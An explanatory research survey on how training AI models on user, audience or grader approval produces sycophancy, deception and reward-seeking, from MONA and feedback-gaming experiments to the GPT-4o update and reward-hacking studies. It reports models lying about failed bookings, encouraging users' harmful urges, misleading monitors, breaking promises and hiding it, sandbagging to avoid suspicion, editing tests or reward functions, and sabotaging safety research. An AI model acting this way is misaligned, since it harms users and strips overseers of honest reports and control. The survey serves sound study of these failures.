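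In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the nationality on the application made its decisions much worse. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the same change did not affect it.

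In the simplest setting, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box there. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored by pushing both into the hole, but the MONA agent did not block the camera.

MONA's drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, so a human overseer would have rated it poorly. Because of this drawback, the researchers recommended MONA in early 2025 for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities rather than for the models of the time.

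The overseer's approval must also not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of a frozen model finishing the loan task, the trained model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between ordinary training and MONA in the camera task. It also introduced several ways of learning the approval signal, a first step toward finding out how much that signal can depend on outcomes before the protection fails.

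MONA does nothing to prevent flattery within a single answer, and it can still reward the model for influencing the overseer's forecast. In the baker example, honest help scores 0.6 now and has a forecast of 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Dependence scores 0.5 now, so its total is higher if its forecast is above 0.7. An overseer who realises that the baker will stop consulting her accountant might forecast 0.2, but a reassuring explanation from the model could raise that. An overseer who considered only how pleased the baker would be would correctly forecast 0.9 and reward dependence, so the forecast has to measure the baker's interests rather than her future approval. MONA also can't prevent a company from choosing between finished models by how long they keep their users.

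Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that evaluators' forecasts are the main weakness, because the answer being rated can distort them. They trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated the assistant straight after its advice, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. Liang and colleagues then had another model simulate what happened after each purchase, and showed customers the result before they rated the assistant. With this change, satisfaction and real value rose together, and human users also did better with the assistant trained this way.

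Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback given after the outcome can bring back the multi-step strategies that MONA removes. Which danger matters more depends on what the model has done to the evaluator. If the baker rated the advice again after a year, she would catch a false claim about rent because she would have seen the bills. But if she had become dependent on the chatbot, her later rating would be the 0.9 that rewards it for making her dependent.

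## What training on user and audience approval has produced

Training AI models on users' approval has readily produced flattery and lies. There is much less evidence that it has changed users in lasting ways, partly because most experiments end after a reply or two.

### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers wanted thumbs because companies collect them, but language models were very bad at giving them only occasionally, as people do. So the researchers ranked the conversations by rating and counted the top sixteenth as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these, had the updated model talk to a new batch of simulated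 users, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

The model could learn only from its own replies, and at first these were almost never harmful, except sometimes when it gave advice. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

In the first setting, users revealed their opinions when asking about politics. The model already tended to agree with them, and it learned to agree strongly with any view, however extreme. The model was only agreeing with users, since they held these opinions before the conversation began.

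The second setting was a therapy app whose users described an urge to drink, gamble, steal or hurt someone, and gave higher ratings to replies that supported the urge. The trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that taking medicine from work to sell was "more like a temporary loan". Here too the model agreed with the user, though with a wish instead of an opinion, and it added excuses of its own.

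In the third setting, users asked for help booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that, and they gave low ratings when the model admitted it. The trained model often misled users by claiming that the booking had gone through or by asking for more details as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. That reply works by changing what users want, since a failed booking doesn't matter to someone who no longer wants to go.

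The fourth setting comes closest to changing the evaluator. Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping their medication. After the model's reply, the simulation estimated how likely the user was to take the risk. Users who took it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. An early reply therefore raised later ratings by changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting is unrealistic, since the harmful choice always turned out well.

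They called these behaviours "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", an older term they thought suited deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a person's values. The experiment could not have shown such effects because each simulated user lasted only one or two replies. Training on longer conversations was too unstable to show whether they would occur.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

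Because few people in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the others did not. Background notes on each user described the gameable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else proper advice.

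For example, suppose gameable users rate validation at 0.9 and honesty at 0.4, while other users rate validation at 0.1 and honesty at 0.8.

| What the model does | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from others (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is always honest | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.792 |
| Always validates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Validates gameable users only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.802 |

Targeting gameable users gets an average rating only 0.01 higher than honesty does, but the difference is 0.5 within conversations with those users, where training strengthens the behavior. A company watching its average rating would have no reason to investigate such a small improvement.

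With these ratings, the model gains 0.5 by validating a gameable user and loses 0.7 by validating anyone else, so validation raises its expected rating only when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 0.7/1.2, or 58%. If only one user in fifty is gameable, reaching that threshold takes a clue that is about 69 times as common among gameable users as among the rest.

The clue in the background notes that identified gameable users didn't have to concern gullibility. In another test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users owned red things, such as a lucky red armband, and the others owned blue ones. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target users the notes called gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a model more careful at first. A model can validate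 people with red armbands without understanding what makes someone easy to influence, so this result fits a narrow learned rule at least as well as a general policy for handling evaluators.

Targeting became much less precise when the researchers removed the notes and gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Half the users in these tests were gameable. If only 2% were, and the model behaved harmfully at the same rates, then under the invented ratings its harmful behaviour would gain 0.02 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0075 from gameable users and lose 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.7 ≈ 0.137 from the others, so training would push it back towards honesty. The 2% result therefore depends on good information about each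 user, which a chatbot with a memory is more likely to have than a model judged by anonymous raters.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe and unsafe answers into every round of training. This made little difference, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. One likely reason is that general safety examples seldom involve the users and requests that triggered the harmful replies.

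They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried simply asking it whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful, giving it written principles to apply, and having it score harm from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed. They also tried treating the rejected conversations as thumbs down instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

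In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge missed much of this subtler steering, even though it could see every failed booking and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

Filtering failed differently in the therapy and political settings. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still came to produce harmful replies consistently after training only on borderline ones. This can happen if the best-rated conversations that pass the filter are those closest to being rejected. Each round of training then moves the model slightly further toward harmful replies, and nothing counteracts this unless rejected conversations count as thumbs down.

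Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in therapy. One of the sycophancy tests adds the user's guess to a quiz question, and the other asks for feedback on work the user says they like or wrote. Neither test includes a user looking for permission to gamble. To find behaviour that depends on such users, a developer has to test the model on conversations like those it trained on, which outsiders usually can't do.

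Williams and colleagues did not test any of this on real users, which would have been costly and, in settings like these, ethically difficult. They cited Wen and colleagues' study of human judges as support, but the later reanalysis has weakened the reading half of that study. They also noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That is suggestive, but those platforms may also have differed in their safety training or their users. The experiment shows what training can do if gameable users exist and are recognisable, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

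### Good reasons for bad advice

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. One user had gone three days without methamphetamine and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes said he was overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model reasoned that the drug would help him keep his job, and recommended it. When the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model warned him against a relapse.

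In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. When asked directly whether recommending drugs was ever excusable, it answered no. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who can build elaborate arguments for what they already want to do.

In the methamphetamine example, the model also wrote that it should validate the man's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This is weak evidence of a desire for lasting influence, because the instructions gave the model the role of a therapist and told it repeatedly to find the root of its motivation. Milder instructions had produced only vague answers. The reasoning a model writes in such a scratchpad also may not be what produced its reply.

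Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether motivated reasoning appears more widely. They trained five versions of Llama 3 8B to write out their reasoning and to favour one kind of answer. One version learned to comply with harmful requests. The other four each learned to recommend one type of option: risky choices, safe choices, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. Each version then received written principles that called for the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed these principles less and less, and in their reasoning they increasingly reinterpreted the principles to fit what they had learned. One model wrote that a racist essay would do good by angering people and so raising awareness of racism.

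One model was trained to be cautious and another to take risks, and both explained away instructions to do the opposite. The distortion can therefore appear whenever a trained habit conflicts with an instruction, even without a harmful aim or a user to please.

The models' reasoning can also mislead an evaluator. Howe and Carroll had the original Llama 3 8B check whether answers followed the principles, first seeing only the answer and then also the reasoning. In all five tasks, training increased the number of violations that this monitor caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases. That is only partly reassuring, because companies often use small models as monitors to save time and money. The training had not rewarded the models for persuading a monitor, so a model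 can mislead an evaluator without having learned to try.

### Winning customers, voters and readers

A company may care less about one user's rating than about beating a competitor. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience had said about each message.

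The table gives the results for models trained with text feedback, which on average won slightly more often. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself. The last column shows how often another AI model judged that a message contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other two tasks).

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages, before and after |
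|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another example, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it couldn't check either claim against the original text.

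The paper's summary makes the trade-off look worse than these figures do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 14.0% is a relative change, from 2.28% to 2.60%. The two numbers also come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%. The summary's election figures also combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The social media figures do describe the same trained model, and its disinformation nearly tripled.

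Deception can't explain most of Llama's improvement in sales. The share of its pitches that were deceptive rose by only 0.32 percentage points after training. Even if each additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, deception would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. By the same calculation, deception accounts for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained on social media. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, unless the AI judge missed many misleading messages. Deception in this experiment looks more like a by-product of training for persuasion than the main reason the models won more often.

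El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions from Llama before and after training. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, so the gain in appeal extended beyond the simulated audience to real people. The test didn't measure whether anyone believed a false claim.

Populist rhetoric rose too, from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign messages and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. A message that attacks "the radical progressive left" may contain no false statements, and is closer to telling supporters what they want to hear than to lying. Each member of the simulated audience chose only once, so the experiment provides no evidence of lasting influence.

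### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew, is the clearest case from a widely used product. OpenAI wrote that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

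User ratings were one of several causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose the main signal gives flattery −0.3 and user ratings give it +1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery scores −0.17 overall, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it scores +0.09, so training encourages it. A moderate change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if each signal's score for flattery stays the same.

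Approval also helped decide which version OpenAI released. The company tested a handful of its many candidates on some of its users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it.

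Choosing a model by how often people return to it can favour lasting influence, but choosing once among a handful of candidates selects for it far more weakly than thousands of training steps would. The behaviour OpenAI described was mostly agreement, and nothing in its account suggests that the model had learned to make people dependent.

The effects on some users nevertheless lasted a long time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update can't have caused all of these crises, since it lasted only a few days. OpenAI replaced it with a version from March, which it called more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. These cases show that a chatbot's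 influence can outlast a conversation, but not how much of that influence came from training on approval.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good. In its first statement, it had also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who holds the narrow view would recommend the first two changes, but giving more weight to long-term satisfaction could also reward a model for making users dependent.

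In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as its default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found the new model cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

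OpenAI had already reversed one decision to retire GPT-4o after users complained when it announced that it would withdraw the model on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, but that they were protesting fiercely. Users' attachment to the model had kept it in service longer, roughly as high standing can help a person keep a position. There is no sign that GPT-4o tried to bring this about.

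### Training on live users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta reports a controlled trial on real users. It compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how heavily training weighted the predicted likelihood that a user would react with a heart. Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety were the same for all three. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the versions.

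A weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Users gave hearts to only about one reply in 1,000, so the larger increase is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The replies became more cheerful, and the biggest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The model's helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

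The most heavily trained version also began saying goodbye to people who were still talking. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

Meta's model tried to end conversations, which a model that wanted influence over its users would be unlikely to do. HH, which OpenAI chose partly because people came back to it, had the opposite fault of trying to keep users talking. The comparison is loose because the companies' models and methods differed in many other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if models learn whatever habits their grader rewards. In Meta's trial, the model adopted a more pleasing tone and exploited a flaw in the grader. The trial doesn't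 show deception, although Meta found that its heart predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

The coding company Cursor trains on live users much more often. In an undated post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they can release a new version of their model, Composer, as often as every five hours. They turn users' responses into rewards. In one trial, users kept slightly more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

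Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad score, neither of which flattered or deceived the user. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making far fewer edits.

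Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests, because they are trying to get something done, and that each trick a model finds shows developers a flaw to fix. This is a reasonable defence of live training for code, which usually fails visibly when it is wrong, but it is less convincing for personal advice, where a user may stay pleased with a bad answer for months.

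### What users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading individual users' messages. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users consulted Claude before almost every decision, even whether to shower or eat first, and dismissed other people who might have helped them.

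The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This doesn't show that people liked the harmful part, because the ratings applied to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. But a developer who trained on the ratings directly would risk rewarding the harmful behavior.

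A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did somewhat better. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to invite harmful replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the replies that the reward model scored highest. This selection did not change the rate of harmful replies much. Training with that reward model would not have pushed a model strongly towards encouraging dependence, but it would not have corrected one that already did.

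Users' ratings depended on whether they had noticed the harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such conversations received a much lower share of thumbs up than average. Other users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement, and ended relationships or confronted supposed plotters as a result. Most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended, and conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received more thumbs up than average.

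## Whether models come to track graders and overseers in general

A model that learns to flatter the users of a therapy app may have learned only about those users, not about evaluators in general. The case that training produces social ambition requires the more general learning, because Cotra's argument depends on the model having one policy for handling every evaluator rather than a separate habit for each.

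A model that has learned to care about its developers' wishes and one that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, or when the models believe it does. Watching a model work therefore rarely shows which of the two it has learned.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, measured this by changing what models believed.

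The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and company style guides. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader gave higher scores to code that used double quotation marks, while users preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described an AI following either preference, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers counted the quotation marks of each kind. The choice doesn't affect how a program runs, so a model has little reason to choose one style over the other except to please someone.

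Stating the grader's preference in a prompt works badly because capable models often recognise the trick. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote what the user wanted. Giving a model only one authority's preference caused a different problem. When a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it inferred that the leaders favoured it too. Giving the model two authorities with conflicting preferences prevents this kind of inference.

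The measure compares how often the two copies show a behaviour:

gap = log-odds(behaviour when the grader favours it and a rival opposes it) − log-odds(behaviour when the rival favours it and the grader opposes it)

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over the other authority's. A gap of zero means that swapping the preferences made no difference, either because the model ignored both authorities or because it gave them equal weight. Log-odds make it possible to compare a behaviour that is already very common or very rare with one that isn't.

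To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the original model's lean towards the grader, which the training had to overcome. Even so, a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence about any single model. The method is more reliable for comparing a model with an earlier version of itself.

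### An honesty promise

The researchers used it this way on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, taking four checkpoints (saved versions) from one long training run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preferences gained influence during training relative to those of users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The rise in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

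Højmark and colleagues then ran a test about honesty instead of coding style. An agent needs an editing tool to finish a programming task, but can get the access it needs only by promising its supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
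|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid a bad outcome.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before the researchers gave it any documents. The documents describing the grader as wanting the task finished therefore made little difference, and nearly all the change came from the documents describing the grader as wanting honesty. Those documents also described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the task finished, yet the model usually left it unfinished. This counts against Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task, although it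 is one model in one kind of situation. Reading so much about honesty may also have made the models more honest in general, since the early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than it had before. But both sets discussed honesty, so this can't easily explain the difference between the two late copies.

The late checkpoint sometimes stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. In one transcript the researchers selected, it wrote that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, and described its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor". It used the tool and didn't tell the user that it had broken its promise.

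Højmark and colleagues also tested the effect of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks the models could pass by editing the tests. They measured how far each model followed the grader's preference on something unrelated, the style in which it built lists. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

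The documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change how it builds lists, so a narrow habit doesn't easily explain this result. The small effect in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that the training had changed Kimi less.

Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of the same tendency in Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader when neither the prompt nor its reasoning had mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding activity in Claude Fable 5, the model's training reward fell. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This last case is a clear example of influence over an evaluator,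 because the model chose its answer to affect what a checker would believe.

### Tracking a grader without wanting esteem

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave. They come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, that could mean there was none or that the documents had failed to change the model's beliefs.

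A more important limit is that the run aimed to improve o3's capabilities, not to win people's approval. The grader in the invented documents was a program that scored code. The study therefore shows that a model can come to track whatever scores it, but not that human approval has this effect. When the grader and users were in conflict in the documents, the late checkpoint tended to side with the grader, so what it had learned was not a general wish to please people.

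Højmark and colleagues point out that the measure also can't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. A model that values high scores in themselves and one that seeks them to avoid being changed by its developers will both follow the grader for as long as the grader's scores matter.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other aims that training could produce for much the same reasons. A model might want each of its actions to be reinforced, or it might want to be deployed, whatever its score. Wanting to be deployed is closer to social ambition, because many people rely on a widely deployed model. But as long as good scores lead to deployment, a model that wants to be deployed would behave much like one that wants good scores.

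### How far learned cheating spreads

If training gives a model a general aim, that aim should also affect behavior that was never rewarded. In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) looked for this by training models on a series of tasks with increasing scope for gaming. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, although no task had trained them to do so. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but it continued after the models were retrained not to game the earlier tasks and given harmlessness training.

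The experiment is historically important because it linked mild gaming to serious tampering. It is weak evidence about present models, because ordinary training may never present such a neat progression. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", which in their scheme describes the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the danger.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, moved closer to ordinary practice by using coding tasks from Anthropic's training. They first told their models about some ways to cheat, either in training documents or in a prompt. The models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways. They sabotaged AI safety research, cooperated with malicious people, and pretended to accept their training while planning to resist it.

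Outsiders couldn't inspect Anthropic's models or tasks, so two teams built open versions of the experiment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Honest code would fail these tests, but the model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. Once models discovered this, they soon cheated nearly every time. Their misconduct on unrelated tests rose as the cheating began, but it didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

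Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got a less consistent result at the UK AI Security Institute. They tested models from the Olmo and gpt-oss families, which learned to cheat in most runs when the prompt described the tricks, but the amount of wider misconduct varied greatly. In one test, the model is a trading assistant whose program will expand if another human manager is caught breaking the rules. The Olmo models that had learned about cheating from documents framed a colleague in 15 to 65% of attempts, though they gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions only 2 to 4% of the time. The 65% result is harder to interpret because identical training without any chance to cheat also made that model somewhat worse.

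Framing a colleague to gain a larger role doesn't by itself show that the model was seeking influence, even though it resembles ambition. Expanding the program would also increase its returns, and a trading assistant's job is to earn returns.

Golechha and colleagues found a hint that one of their cheating models was tracking its overseers. Adding a sentence to the prompt about being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than adding one about behaving well. The samples were small, and the researchers are not confident in the effect.

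Gaming that a model learns in one setting therefore sometimes spreads to many others and sometimes to hardly any. For instance, the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on feedback from gameable users often did no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy.

### When developers permit the cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could limit the spread by adding a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct didn't follow. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) gives the reduction as 75 to 90%. When the researchers used standard RLHF safety training instead, up to 70% of the misconduct remained.

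Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect. One of their prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with prompts that permitted cheating did cheat, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

The likely explanation is that an update strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. If a model cheats knowing that it shouldn't, that includes its willingness to do something wrong, but if the prompt permits cheating, the same action can come from following instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related benefit, which is that the permission ties cheating to an unusual prompt that ordinary users won't send, so cheating is less connected to how the model behaves for them.

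In the bakery example, a developer who knows that a grader overrates praise could tell the model in the training prompt that this exercise rewards praise regardless of the plan's quality. The model would still learn to praise bad plans during the exercise, but it would have less reason to learn that it is the kind of adviser who misleads bakers.

The ambition view has trouble explaining this. Permission doesn't change which actions earn reward, so if repeated success at exploiting a grader were enough to give a model a general drive to outwit people, models with permission should acquire that drive too. The results suggest that much of the spread depends on what the model associates with cheating. Models are trained on a great deal of human writing in which people who cheat are also dishonest in other ways, so learning to cheat may make those other kinds of dishonesty more likely. This explanation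 is closer to the third view, in which models get much of their social behaviour by imitating people.

It doesn't rule out a general aim. Jose and Stastny's tests measured misconduct, and a model could track its grader closely without misbehaving on any of them. Permission may even encourage tracking, since one version of it told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests. It would help settle this to give models that cheated with permission the same opposite beliefs that Højmark and colleagues gave o3. If these models followed the grader's preferred coding style as closely as models that cheated without permission, then permission would have stopped the misconduct but left the reward-seeking.

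The grading view has more support, though a narrow failure of grading can still have broad effects. When Jose and Stastny repaired the faulty tests, the same training produced neither cheating nor the rise in misconduct, as one would expect if the fault lay in the grading. But when the faults remained and nobody had permitted the cheating, the misconduct spread to situations unrelated to programming. Developers can permit cheating only if they know about a flaw, or at least suspect it, before training rewards the model for exploiting it.

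Permission isn't yet a reliable remedy either. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on a small Olmo model and found no clear benefit. On the two tests that showed the most misconduct, models given permission had the highest rates. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also raises the concern that common remedies can hide misconduct until something in the context triggers it. A model could then pass a developer's tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled its training.

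Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance, with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed convinced, speaking well of cheating even when the researchers argued against it and approving of examples of its own cheating. But when it then learned to cheat in training, it became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without having seen the documents.

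In another trial, the documents linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't have. The model trained on these documents did reason more about consequences after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

Højmark and colleagues use the same technique. Which quotation marks a grader prefers is new information to a model, so documents should teach it well. Beliefs about what graders think of honesty may conflict with the model's older associations and take hold less completely. But a belief that failed to take hold would normally make the two copies more alike, so this is unlikely to explain the 78-point difference.

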